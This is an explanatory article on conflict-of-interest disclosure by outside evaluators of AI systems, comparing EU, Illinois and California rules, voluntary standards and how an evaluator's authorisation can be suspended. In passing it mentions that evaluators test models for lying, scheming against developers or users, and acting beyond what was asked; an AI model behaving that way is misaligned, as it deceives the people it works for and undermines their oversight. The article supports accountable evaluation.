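# Conflict-of-interest disclosure by evaluators of AI systems, and suspension for failing to disclose

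## Who evaluates AI systems and what counts as a conflict of interest

Conflict-of-interest disclosure by evaluators of AI systems means that outside testers declare their ties to the companies that build the systems, such as fees, shares, a former job or a marriage. Knowing about these ties helps readers judge how far to trust the results. Some governments have begun to give evaluators official standing, which an authority may be able to suspend or withdraw for reasons that could include hiding a tie. Financial auditing and medical publishing have had disclosure rules for decades, but the rules for AI evaluators are new, and as of December 2026 many are voluntary.

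An evaluator is a person or organisation that tests, audits or verifies an AI system without working for its developer, the company that builds it. Researchers usually give the system a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes. Some tests measure ability in areas such as hacking or biology, where a capable system could help a criminal. Others check for unwanted behaviour, such as lying or doing things the system wasn't asked to do, and some examine the developer's safety procedures instead of the model. In response to the results, a developer may make a model that is very good at biology refuse certain requests from the general public, or postpone the release of a model that lies.

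Developers run such tests themselves, usually with better access than any outsider gets. But *Independent Evaluations* (2024), from NTIA, a US government agency that advises on telecommunications and information policy, concluded that self-assessment was unlikely to be enough, partly because companies may be more forgiving of themselves. In Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, similarly complained that companies write their own tests and then grade themselves.

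The other reason is secrecy. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company, which develops the Claude models, cannot publish everything that bears on safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Outside evaluators see the material and publish their reasoned conclusions. Their ties to the company matter so much because nobody outside can repeat an inspection of its private records, whereas sceptics can often repeat an ordinary scientific experiment. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research, the evaluators could state their main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, so readers have to take much of the report on trust.

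### The evaluators

The best-known evaluators are nonprofits. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced systems. Donations pay for most of its work, and it accepts no money from AI companies. SecureBio, also a nonprofit, tests what models can do in biology.

Commercial firms do similar work for a fee. Apollo Research, which specialises in testing whether models scheme against their developers or users, asks the organisations it works for to pay a fair market rate. The consulting firm Accenture evaluates Anthropic from inside the company, and the defence contractor Booz Allen evaluates AI systems for its clients. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 proposal for audits of the leading companies, would allow both nonprofits and for-profit firms to conduct them. Academics and civil society groups also evaluate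 AI, often without an invitation from the developer.

Governments have their own testing institutes, and some of these test models jointly, but the participants do not all have the same control over a joint test. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) reviews the three published joint exercises of an international network of ten such institutes. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Kenya's institute first annotated data and later designed test tasks, but there is no record of it running a model itself.

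Finally, a regulator can appoint individual experts, as the EU's AI Act allows the European Commission to do when it evaluates general-purpose models. British financial regulation has an older version, the "skilled person" review. Either the regulator or the regulated firm picks the reviewer, and the firm pays in both cases.

Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a nonprofit that has pushed for laws on outside verification of AI, told NPR that the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. But demand is growing quickly. In September 2026 executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a White House document pledging to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators.

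### How evaluators come to depend on developers

Fees are the most obvious tie between an evaluator and a developer, because an evaluator that wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) compares this with the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, when a bank that did not get a top rating from one agency could take its securities to another. The size at which a fee is considered to create dependence is a matter of convention, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that other fields typically set it at 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees.

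Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) defends charging for evaluations, arguing that a working evaluation industry needs fair pay. However, Apollo refuses any payment that depends on the result, and it takes no separate grants or investments from organisations it evaluates. A developer can also pay an evaluator for other work. Accenture has a second arrangement with Anthropic, to promote the use of Anthropic's AI tools by businesses, and NPR found that the two companies' press releases about the evaluation did not address the possible conflict.

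Turning down fees does not remove every incentive. Developers give METR access to models and free tokens, the units companies use to measure and charge for model use. METR uses these for research and engineering as well as for evaluations. Such non-monetary help is called in-kind support. METR has disclosed that free use and its work on unreleased models give it a reason to stay on cordial terms with the companies.

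Access may give developers the most influence over evaluators, because they can withdraw it. Adan and colleagues consider a philanthropic grant to be under the evaluator's control, since the funder cannot take it back during the funded period, but consider credits from a provider to be only partly so. They draw on earlier research by Meredith Whittaker, who argued that researchers who depend on industry's infrastructure feel pressure to avoid findings that could jeopardize their future access, even if nobody censors them. Developers also set the timetable. SecureBio agreed with OpenAI on five business days to test a model before its release and narrowed the scope of its work, but then got only four. Under the voluntary standard that SecureBio follows, an independent evaluation often needs at least twenty.

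Newer arrangements put evaluators inside the developer's offices. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reported in October 2026 that six METR employees had received company hardware, office space and access to internal tools. METR may publish without Anthropic's approval, subject to limited redactions. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including Apollo Research, METR and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, judged that the terms fell short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had promised. Such access lets evaluators see far more, but it also means they spend months among the people whose work they are judging. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, acknowledge that long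 proximity could weaken independence, and suggest that off-site colleagues periodically review the findings.

People also move between AI developers and evaluators. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, a critical blog post, names a researcher who left OpenAI for METR and then worked on a METR report that evaluated OpenAI. He also cites METR's disclosures about its Anthropic assessment, during which one evaluator was in job talks with Anthropic. The hope of a future job, or of an invitation to the next evaluation, is harder to identify than a past job because it may exist only in the evaluator's mind.

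Shares are easier to document. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that many experts on the most advanced AI hold equity in the companies that make it. A developer can also own a stake in an evaluator. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire now assesses Anthropic's rival OpenAI. An evaluator partly owned by a competitor of the company it assesses could have a motive to be harsh instead of lenient. Bak-Coleman, who raises the case, acknowledges that the public announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

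Family ties and friendships can also create conflicts of interest. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that a lead outside investigator of a security incident at OpenAI is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR said that he was appointed after the investigation ended. METR has also disclosed that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some AI company staff, and that some people who worked on one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with such staff.

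Evaluators can have indirect ties to AI companies through their donors. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) describes billionaires who invest in AI companies and also fund the charities that set up evaluators. METR refuses donations from employees of the leading AI companies, but that rule does not cover investors who are not employees.

Political and ideological commitments are the hardest ties to identify. Critics have faulted several evaluators for their closeness to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has put a lot of money into preventing AI catastrophes. Kalkar and colleagues worry that evaluators and developers' staff who share social circles and views about risk will also share blind spots. They would let evaluators hold opinions as long as these don't determine the findings in advance, but they leave open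 how anyone could measure this. The direction of the bias is also less clear than it is for someone who owns shares in a developer. An evaluator who thinks advanced AI is extremely dangerous may trust a developer whose founders think the same, or may be too quick to report alarming results.

### Actual, potential and perceived conflicts

UKRI, Britain's public research funding body, defines a conflict of interest in its guidance *Conflicts of interests* as a situation in which a person's ability to exercise judgement in one role "is, could be, or is seen to be" impaired or influenced by another role or relationship. The three parts of the quoted phrase correspond to actual, potential and perceived conflicts, the types that most rules distinguish.

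An actual conflict exists when a competing interest bears on the evaluator's current work, for example when an evaluator tests a company's model while owning shares in that company. A potential conflict would become actual if something foreseeable happened, for example if an evaluator owns shares in a developer whose models they are not testing now but may well test next year. A perceived conflict is a tie that a reasonable outsider could think affects the evaluator's judgement, whether or not it does. An evaluator whose close friend works in the developer's sales department may be perfectly fair, but people who learn of the friendship may wonder.

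What counts as a perceived conflict depends on whose perception matters. Under METR's policy, as Bak-Coleman quotes it, staff write down the full details of a possible conflict and then consider whether a reasonable person outside METR, on reading them, would trust the assessment materially less. Rumours do not count, because this imagined reader knows all the facts, and neither do small losses of trust. The UKRI wording sets no such threshold and does not specify who must perceive the conflict. A rule requiring evaluators to declare every perceived conflict would therefore demand much more of them under the UKRI wording than under METR's.

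None of the three types is misconduct. UKRI states that a conflict does not necessarily imply wrongdoing by anyone, but that the person must recognise it, disclose it and either eliminate it or manage it properly. In a field this small, an experienced evaluator with no ties would be unusual. Failing to disclose a tie may be misconduct even when the test was sound, because readers cannot allow for a tie they do not know about. It is not always misconduct, since people sometimes forget a tie or honestly misjudge what a form requires.

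### What can follow from a tie

The lightest response to an evaluator's conflict of interest is a declaration of interests, a written statement given before work starts and updated when things change. The evaluator continues working, and readers decide how much to discount the findings. A heavier response is recusal, which means stepping aside from one task while keeping one's general standing. Apollo Research recuses anyone with a financial interest in the organisation under evaluation. Recusal can also be partial. When two American heart associations write medical guidelines, a panel member with a relevant company tie may join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations the tie affects.

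An evaluator can end some ties to a company, for example by selling shares in it. Other ties may be prohibited even if the evaluator discloses them. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends barring lead auditors from holding direct equity in the company they audit, while requiring other team members only to disclose theirs. It also recommends cooling-off periods, during which a person may not move between an auditor and a company it has audited.

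What an authority can do about a hidden tie depends on what it has granted. Authorisation, meaning any official permission or status that lets an evaluator do recognised work, comes in four main forms:

| Form | What the authority does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment | Chooses an expert or firm for a particular job | Experts the European Commission picks to test a model |
| Registration | Enters the evaluator on an official list | California's planned register of AI auditors |
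| Designation | Confers a recognised status after checking expertise and independence | California's scheme for "independent verification organisations" |
| Licence | Grants permission to do a defined kind of work | A bill in the US Congress to license those who assess the largest developers |

Legislators do not use terms such as "license" and "designation" consistently. An Ohio bill offers evaluators an optional "license", which is closer to a designation. Many evaluators working today have no authorisation of any kind and rely on developers for access, so the company they are evaluating is often best placed to end their work.

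Suspension temporarily removes an evaluator's authorisation. The authority can lift it, for instance once the evaluator has corrected its conflict-of-interest declaration. Termination, which statutes also call withdrawal or revocation, is lasting, and an evaluator that wants to return generally has to qualify again. A fine leaves the authorisation in place. As a milder step, Kalkar and colleagues propose pausing new assignments and reviewing an evaluator's designation after serious or repeated faults in its work, which would leave time to establish what happened.

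Rules for evaluators have to settle which ties evaluators must declare and what should happen when they fail to declare one.

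## What AI evaluators have to disclose today

As of December 2026, experts who advise the European Commission on AI or test models for it have the clearest legal duty to declare their ties. Illinois will require auditors of the largest developers to report their conflicts from 2028, and two California laws from September 2026 will set requirements for AI auditors by 2028 and 2029. None of these laws covers evaluators that test a model at its developer's invitation, as METR and Apollo Research usually do. Those evaluators disclose whatever their own policies, contracts or voluntary standards call for.

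If a rule forbids certain ties but doesn't require evaluators to declare them, an evaluator who wrongly decides that a tie is harmless may take the job without anyone else ever hearing of it. The EU relies mostly on declarations and California's registration law almost entirely on prohibitions, while Illinois uses both.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act provides for a scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts to support the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the Act. The experts can send the office formal warnings about general-purpose models, which can do many different kinds of task. Article 10 of *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (European Commission, 2025) requires them to list any interest that may compromise their independence, impartiality and objectivity, or that "may reasonably be perceived to compromise" them.

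The regulation therefore covers perceived conflicts if the perception is reasonable. Unlike METR's policy, it does not require a material loss of trust, so on a plain reading an expert has to declare even a small tie if a reasonable person could think it mattered.

The declaration also covers relevant circumstances of "close family members", a phrase the regulation doesn't define. A husband or wife surely counts, but it is less clear whether a brother-in-law does. Article 10 also sets no look-back period, so an expert has to judge whether even a job that ended eight years ago could still reasonably seem to matter. The Commission issues the declaration form with its call for applications and could use the form to ask more precise questions.

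Experts submit the declaration when they apply. They update it before their appointment (or before they go on the reserve list) and again whenever their circumstances change. The regulation sets no deadline in days.

Article 12 requires the panel's secretariat to post members' names, CVs and declarations on a public Commission website without undue delay. The CVs are a useful check on the declarations, because they should show where an expert used to work even if the expert didn't think an old job worth declaring. People on the reserve list also file declarations, but Article 12 requires publication only for experts the Commission has appointed.

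Some ties are prohibited even if they are declared. During the two-year term, a panel member may not work for any provider (the AI Act's term for a developer) or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. The rule covers all providers of AI systems, not just the makers of the largest models. An ordinary chatbot subscription is a contract with a provider, but it seems unlikely to affect anyone's independence. The Commission also considers possible conflicts each time it gives a member a task, so it may find a panel member unsuitable for a particular one.

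In July 2026 the European Commission added rules for the experts it appoints to evaluate general-purpose models on its behalf, who can be panel members or outsiders. Article 3(1) of its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lists the factors it must consider when it assesses whether a candidate is independent of developers. These include shared ownership, governance, management, personnel or resources, as well as contracts with the developer under evaluation or any other developer over at least the 12 months before the evaluation.

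The words "any other" make this rule broader than most, because the Commission must also consider an evaluator's recent work for a competitor. The 12 months is a minimum, so the Commission may look further back. The list also includes earlier appointments by the Commission, presumably because an expert who depends on repeat work from a regulator may want to please it.

Each appointed expert must also make the declaration described in Article 10(3) of the Commission's 2025 regulation, so perceived conflicts and close family count here too. But the cross-reference does not include the rules on updating or publishing declarations. Appointed experts must remain independent throughout, yet Article 3 contains no explicit duty to report a change. It also doesn't require the Commission to publish outside experts' declarations, although panel members' declarations are already public.

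Developers, unlike the public, may send the Commission reasoned observations if they doubt that the expert appointed to test their model meets the criteria. This could bring hidden ties to light, but probably only those that might bias the expert against the developer. A developer has good reason to report that an evaluator recently worked for a competitor, but little reason to report that the evaluator is married to one of the developer's own shareholders.

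The 2026 regulation is stricter in one respect about the people developers hire than about evaluators. If the Commission proposes to fine a developer, the developer can hire outside lawyers and technical experts to read confidential documents in the case. If one of them goes to work for the developer or a competitor during the investigation or in the three years after it, both that person and the developer must promptly inform the Commission. Article 3 places no similar duty on the evaluators, who can take a job with the developer after the evaluation ends without telling anyone.

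### Illinois

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Public Act 104-0538) applies to large frontier developers, which are companies that train models with very large amounts of computing power and, together with their affiliates, have annual revenue above $500 million. From 1 January 2028, Section 10(d) requires each developer to hire an independent auditor every year. A company that reaches that size later has 90 days before the duty starts. The auditor checks whether the developer has met the Act's requirements, which include publishing and following a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

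The Act forbids a developer to hire an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other, such as shares. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, so Goodfire could not audit Anthropic while Anthropic kept its stake. The clause would not stop Goodfire from auditing OpenAI, because Anthropic would not be a party to that audit.

The Act does not define "financial interest". A fee cannot count as one, since the Act allows developers to pay their auditors as long as neither the payment nor its amount depends on the results. It is less clear whether the ban applies when a member of the audit team owns shares in the developer. The ban covers the "third party" that the developer retains, which will normally be a firm, and the firm itself may own no shares.

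Ties like this should appear in the auditor's report, which has to list the personnel involved, describe the auditor's procedures for managing conflicts of interest and include any conflicts those personnel have. The lead auditor signs the report to certify the results. However, the Act does not define a conflict of interest, so auditors could reasonably disagree about whether to report a merely perceived one. It also sets no look-back period for the audit team's ties and does not mention their families.

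The developer publishes the report, with redactions, on its website within 30 days of receiving it. It also sends the redacted version to the state's attorney general and to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security. The Act allows redactions only to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws, and the developer generally has to describe what type of material it removed and why. An auditor's shareholding would not normally fit any of these grounds, although a privacy law might protect some personal details.

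However, the public learns about a conflict at the same time as the findings. No state body reviews the auditor's ties before the audit begins, and the Act does not require the auditor to report a tie that arises during the work until the final report.

The Act requires much less disclosure about evaluations outside the annual audit. When a large frontier developer releases a new model, it must publish a summary of the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved in assessing the model's catastrophic risks. The summary does not have to include the evaluators' fees, shareholdings or former jobs, so a developer can comply by naming its evaluators and describing their work.

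Another part of the Act may help outsiders find ties by showing who owns the developers. From 1 January 2027, large frontier developers must file an ownership statement with the state agency. If the company or its ultimate parent is privately held, the statement names everyone who holds a stake of 5% or more, or held one in the previous five years. An official could compare those names with an evaluator's donors or owners. The 5% threshold is much too high to pick up an employee's or a spouse's shares.

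### California

California enacted two related laws on 9 September 2026. AB 1405 creates a register of auditors. From 1 January 2029, only those on it may offer, sell or conduct an audit of the internal controls a company needs to comply with state AI law. SB 813 creates an optional status, independent verification organisation (IVO), for evaluators with particular expertise.

AB 1405 bars certain ties but does not require auditors to disclose them. The final text, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), requires an auditor to turn down an audit if any financial, business, work or other tie "would reasonably be expected to impair" its independence or objectivity. Reasonable pay for the audit does not by itself count as such a tie. An auditor also may not assess its own work, such as a safety process it designed for the company.

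Two of the law's prohibitions concern jobs. Nobody may seek, negotiate for or accept a job with the audited company while taking part in the audit. If METR's assessment of Anthropic had been an audit under this law, the evaluator who was in job talks with Anthropic would have had to end the talks or leave the assessment. The auditor also may not assign anyone to the audit who held a job at the audited company in the previous 12 months, if that job involved material responsibility for, or participation in, the subject of the audit.

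Earlier versions of the law were stricter about jobs. One would have barred an audit if the company had employed the auditor in any role in the previous 12 months, and barred the auditor from accepting a job there for 12 months afterwards. The final law has no cooling-off period after the audit, so an auditor can start work at the company soon after the audit ends, provided they did not discuss the job before then.

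The state will publish the information auditors provide when they register, mainly their contact details, certifications, a description of their services and a standard operating procedure. Auditors must correct this information within 90 days of a material change. The required information does not include their owners, funders or conflicts of interest. The audit report, which goes to the audited company, does not have to disclose conflicts either.

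That report must, however, include a signed statement that the auditor followed the law, which implies that the auditor had no prohibited ties. The statement does not show which ties the auditor considered. Anyone who suspects a prohibited tie, including the auditor's employees, can file a misconduct report with the state. The state's Government Operations Agency can also adopt more professional standards on independence, so it could add a disclosure requirement before the register opens.

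The law treats licensed accountants and accounting firms as meeting its independence requirements if they comply with their profession's own standards, including the code of conduct of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. A registered auditor who is a licensed accountant could therefore be subject to different rules from one who is not, even if both have the same tie to a developer.

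SB 813 leaves more to the state agency, which has until 1 January 2028 to develop the criteria for becoming an IVO, according to the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The agency must consider whether an applicant identifies and manages potential conflicts of interest, and whether it is independent of the companies it assesses in its operations and management. IVOs may charge those companies reasonable market rates but may not accept payment that depends on the result. Applicants will have to supply enough information to address the criteria, and documents that let the agency check it. How much they must reveal about individual employees will depend on what the agency asks.

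An IVO sends the agency and the state legislature an annual report, starting no sooner than 12 months after its designation. The report describes changes to the information in its application and any changes to its governance policies or funding sources that are relevant to conflicts of interest or independence. This is the closest either California law comes to a continuing disclosure duty, but if an IVO accepted a large grant from a developer's main investor a month after its designation, the state might not learn of it for eleven months. The IVO may also redact trade secrets, which could conceivably include the terms of a funding agreement.

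According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the first version of the bill would have required the attorney general to adopt regulations containing conflict-of-interest rules for the private bodies that certified AI models. It would also have given developers of certified models some protection in lawsuits. The final law drops that protection and does not require any developer to hire an IVO. It replaces the binding conflict rules with criteria that the agency has to "consider".

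### Voluntary standards

The AI Evaluator Forum is a network of independent evaluation organisations that work in the public interest, according to Transluce's launch notice, *AI Evaluator Forum*. It has published AEF-1, a voluntary standard that sets minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations. Kalkar and colleagues cite a first version updated in December 2025.

Adan and colleagues summarise AEF-1 as a way to check whether an evaluation had enough access, resources, analytic autonomy and transparency about its methods. Evaluators should at least be able to put open-ended queries to the model, and ideally to examine its internal workings. They need enough time, and enough computing power to repeat tests and explore unexpected results. They should also control the evaluation's scope and methods, and how the findings are presented.

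Reporting whether an evaluation met these conditions would show readers how much control the developer had over it, but would not by itself reveal who owns shares or who used to work where. The conditions are also hard to reconcile with rules about in-kind support, because often only the developer can provide the access and computing an evaluator needs. Free credits may make a test more thorough while making the evaluator more dependent on the developer.

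*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard format for describing the circumstances of an evaluation, either in a separate document or in the report itself. Evaluators would describe their expertise and background, how they were chosen and paid, and where the money came from. To protect privacy, they could anonymise and combine the information about their backgrounds, saying for instance that two of nine team members had worked for the developer, without naming them.

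The same study shows how little evaluators used to disclose. The researchers scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025, some by developers and some by outside organisations, on nine aspects of reporting, with 0 for no information, 1 for minimal and 2 for comprehensive. The aspect that includes selection, conflicts of interest and pay had the lowest average, at 0.15. Only three reports covered any of it, mostly for people the developers had recruited to provide human comparison scores.

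All three came from developers, one from Cohere and two from Google. Every report by an outside evaluator scored zero on this aspect, including those by METR, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute. The scale was crude, and the researchers assessed only what the reports contained, so a zero does not mean that an evaluator had a conflict or managed one badly. Some evaluators have since become much more open. METR's recent reports, for example, mention job talks, friendships and free model use.

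Staufer and colleagues interviewed ten people who work on evaluations and heard that reports leave out details about the evaluators partly for lack of time and partly because their writers believe the technical details are enough to show quality. People in the field mostly judged evaluators by reputation. That may work among a few dozen organisations that know each other, but it does not help a legislator or journalist reading one of their reports. The researchers also acknowledge that a fuller reporting format would burden small evaluators and that readers would still struggle to verify its contents.

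### The legal rules compared

| Rule | Who discloses | What they disclose | Close family | Look-back period | Updates | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU scientific panel (in force) | Each expert | Any interest that may compromise independence or may reasonably seem to | Included | None set | Before appointment and after any change | The public |
| EU model evaluations (in force) | Each appointed expert | The same; the Commission also weighs contracts and shared ownership, management, staff or resources | Included | At least 12 months for contracts | No explicit duty | The Commission, and the public if the expert is on the panel |
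| Illinois annual audits (from 2028) | The auditor, in its report | Conflicts of everyone on the audit team | Not mentioned | None set | With each year's report | The public, after the developer's redactions |
| California register, AB 1405 (from 2029) | Nobody | Nothing, but the law bars some ties | Not mentioned | 12 months for some jobs at the audited company | Not applicable to ties | Nobody |
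| California IVOs, SB 813 (criteria due by 2028) | The organisation | How it meets the conflict criteria, then relevant changes in funding and governance policies | Not mentioned | None set | Yearly | The state agency, and the legislature for yearly reports |

The EU's panel rules require the most disclosure, but they cover at most 60 people at a time. The rules likely to affect many more evaluators require less. Three of the five, the EU's rule for model evaluations and both Californian laws, would let at least some evaluators keep most personal ties from the public.

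### One evaluator under each rule

Elena, a hypothetical evaluator, works for a small evaluation firm that wants her to help assess an AI developer's latest model. She worked on the developer's safety team until nine months ago, and her husband owns shares in the developer. The developer also gives her free model credits for her own research. Before joining the developer, she did paid consulting for one of its rivals, which she finished fifteen months ago.

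The table assumes that each rule is fully in effect and applies to the assessment.

| Rule | Job that ended nine months ago | Husband's shares | Free credits | Consulting that ended 15 months ago |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU scientific panel | Declared | Declared | Declared, possibly barred | Declared if it could still reasonably seem to matter |
| EU model evaluations | Declared and weighed | Declared | Declared and probably weighed | Declared on the same condition; outside the 12-month minimum |
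| Illinois annual audits | Probably in the report | Probably in the report | Unclear | Probably missed |
| California AB 1405 | Barred, not disclosed | Possibly barred, not disclosed | Possibly barred, not disclosed | Probably missed |
| California SB 813 | Left to her firm | Left to her firm | Left to her firm | Left to her firm |

Elena's old job is the easiest tie to detect. Her employment contract counts as a contract within the period that the Commission must examine when it appoints experts to test models. Under AB 1405, her firm could not assign her to the safety audit, because she worked on safety at the developer within the past 12 months. If she had worked in the developer's recruitment department, the specific ban would not apply. Her firm would then have to decide whether a job that ended nine months ago could reasonably be expected to impair her objectivity, and nobody outside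 the firm would see its decision. The earlier version of AB 1405 would have covered her in either case.

Only the EU rules explicitly mention family. Elena would have to declare her husband's shares to the Commission, and if she sat on the scientific panel, the declaration would be public. In Illinois, the ban on financial interests probably would not apply, because the shares belong to her husband and the developer would be hiring her firm rather than her. The firm should still disclose the shares in the audit report as a team member's conflict, but a careless or self-interested firm could argue that a spouse's investments are not the auditor's conflict.

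AB 1405 does not mention spouses, but its reference to any "other interest or relationship" is broad enough to include them. If the couple lived in California, shares that Elena's husband bought with his earnings during the marriage would normally belong to both of them under the state's property law, and so would be her own financial interest. AB 1405 sets no minimum value, so the firm would have to decide whether a holding of, say, $2,000 could reasonably be expected to affect her judgement.

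The free credits are harder to classify. They have monetary value, but they don't give Elena a share in the developer, and they aren't payment for the audit. The EU panel rules handle this best, since a reasonable person could think that someone who relies on a developer's credits would be reluctant to annoy it. The terms of the credit programme might also be a contract that could affect her independence, in which case she could not keep the credits while serving on the panel. For model evaluations, credits may also count as shared resources.

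Illinois forbids payment that depends on the audit's results. These credits come with no such condition, but the Act leaves unclear whether they are a financial interest. AB 1405 exempts only reasonable compensation for the audit itself, so Elena's firm would have to assess the credits for her separate research under the general test. Under SB 813, an organisation's operational dependence on a company it assesses is relevant. This could be an issue if the whole firm ran its tests on donated credits, but probably not if one employee used them for research.

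The consulting work is the tie most likely to go undisclosed. It could make Elena too harsh on the developer if she hopes for more work from its competitor, or it could make no difference. The work ended three months before the period the Commission must examine, although the Commission may go back further and the developer could raise the matter itself. Illinois's requirement that auditors report conflicts is not limited to ties with the audited company, but a firm could easily conclude that a finished contract with another company is not a conflict. AB 1405's specific job restrictions concern only the audited company. If the competitor had promised Elena another contract next year, her firm would find it much harder to argue that the general ban did not apply.

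## How an evaluator's authorisation can be suspended or ended

An evaluator that hides a conflict of interest can lose its authorisation only if an authority granted it and can revoke it. The EU has such powers over the experts it chooses and the organisations that certify high-risk AI systems. California will have them by 2029, but Illinois will not because it doesn't authorise auditors. A bill in Congress would create a federal licence that officials would have to revoke in certain cases.

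### Members of the EU's scientific panel

The scientific panel has the simplest rule. Article 10(5) of the European Commission's 2025 regulation allows the AI Office to "take all appropriate measures, including dismissing the expert" if a member fails to meet the duties in that article, which include declaring relevant interests and keeping the declaration up to date. An omission is enough, and the AI Office doesn't have to show that the undeclared interest affected the member's work or that the member hid it on purpose.

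Under Article 4, the Commission can also dismiss a member who no longer meets the conditions of independence, so a member who takes a job at a developer could lose their place even if they report the job the same day.

The AI Office can choose whether to act. The phrase "all appropriate measures" seems broad enough to include a warning, a temporary suspension or a bar on a particular task, although dismissal is the only measure the regulation names. If a member forgot to list one day of paid consulting, the office might only ask for a corrected declaration.

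The regulation sets no deadline for a decision and no procedure for the member to respond. Article 41 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights partly makes up for this. It gives people the right to be heard before an EU institution takes an individual measure that would adversely affect them, and requires the institution to give reasons. A member could probably make their case in writing, so hearing them need not take long. The panel's rules of procedure could add detail, since they must include rules for applying the principle of independence.

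After a dismissal, the Commission appoints a replacement for the rest of the term, normally from the reserve list. The provisions on dismissal do not cover the former member's past work. This may not matter much for the panel's formal warnings about a model, which need at least a simple majority, so one vote will rarely decide the outcome. It could matter more for an opinion that the member drafted as rapporteur (the person who leads a task), and nobody has to reopen such an opinion.

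### Experts who test models for the Commission

Different rules apply to the experts whom the European Commission appoints to evaluate general-purpose models. Under Article 3(6) of its July 2026 regulation, the Commission may end an appointment if a material change in the expert's circumstances puts their independence in serious doubt, if the expert fails to protect confidential information adequately, or if the developer submits observations that "manifestly and unequivocally prove" that the expert does not meet the criteria for the job.

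An expert who takes a job with the developer halfway through the evaluation clearly falls under the first ground. An expert who already had such a job and hid it may not, because the expert's circumstances haven't changed, only what the Commission knows about them. Read literally, the regulation gives the Commission a clearer power to remove an expert who openly acquires a tie than one who concealed a tie from the start. This is an interpretation of wording that is only a few months old, and a court might well read it more broadly.

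The ground based on the developer's observations covers ties that existed at the start, but only if the developer raises them and meets a very high standard of proof. Strong evidence from a journalist or a colleague would not be enough. Since developers have little reason to report ties that favour them, ties that would make an evaluation too lenient are the least likely to be caught.

(The drafting also contains a slip. This ground refers to observations under paragraph 4, which concerns the handling of data. The developer's right to object is in paragraph 5, and a court would almost certainly read the reference that way.)

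The Commission probably has other ways to remove an expert who hid a tie, but none is as explicit. The panel's sanctions do not carry over, because the 2026 regulation uses the panel's declaration of interests but not the provision that penalises false or incomplete declarations. If the expert also sits on the panel, the AI Office could dismiss them from it, but this would not by itself end their appointment to evaluate the model.

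The AI Act itself offers a better basis. The European Commission's *Article 92* requires appointed experts to meet the same criteria as panel members, including independence from developers. An expert with a disqualifying tie never met those criteria, so the appointment was unlawful from the start. EU institutions can generally withdraw an unlawful decision within a reasonable time, and someone who obtained the decision by giving false information has weak grounds to object.

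This argument works well for a serious tie, such as a job at the developer. It works less well for a perceived conflict that the expert should have declared but that would not have ruled them out, because the appointment was then lawful and the expert's only fault was the omission. The Commission would also struggle to rely on Article 3(6), which requires "serious doubt" about independence. The duty to declare is broader and covers any interest that could reasonably seem to compromise independence.

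The Commission could avoid these difficulties by writing a right to suspend or dismiss into the terms of each appointment. It could do this however it recruits experts, including by open call, by direct appointment from the scientific panel or through its ordinary procurement procedures. It may also keep a standing list of experts, and it is not obliged to choose the same person from the list again.

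Article 3 does not mention suspension. If a suspicion arises during a test, the Commission has no stated option between letting the expert continue and ending the appointment, though it could presumably ask the expert to stop work for a few days. The article also sets no deadline and does not provide for a hearing, so the expert's main safeguard is again the right to be heard under the Charter.

The regulation has no rule on what happens to an expert's results after the Commission ends the expert's appointment. If the Commission had relied on those results in proposing a fine, the developer would have at least 21 days to respond in writing and could argue that the evaluation was unreliable. If an undisclosed conflict of interest had made the expert too lenient, the developer would have no reason to complain, and the Commission would have to decide for itself whether to repeat the test.

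### Organisations that certify high-risk systems in the EU

The AI Act contains a much fuller procedure for notified bodies, the organisations that national authorities designate to check certain high-risk AI systems before they go on the market. Those systems include some that identify people from their faces or other biometric data. Article 31 of the Act, as the EU adopted it in 2024, requires a notified body to be independent of the company whose system it assesses, that company's competitors and any other operator with an economic interest in the system.

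Under Article 36, the national authority must investigate without delay if it has sufficient reason to think that a notified body no longer meets the requirements or is failing in its obligations. The authority must tell the body its objections and let it respond. If the authority then concludes that the body is at fault, it must restrict, suspend or withdraw the designation, depending on how serious the failure is.

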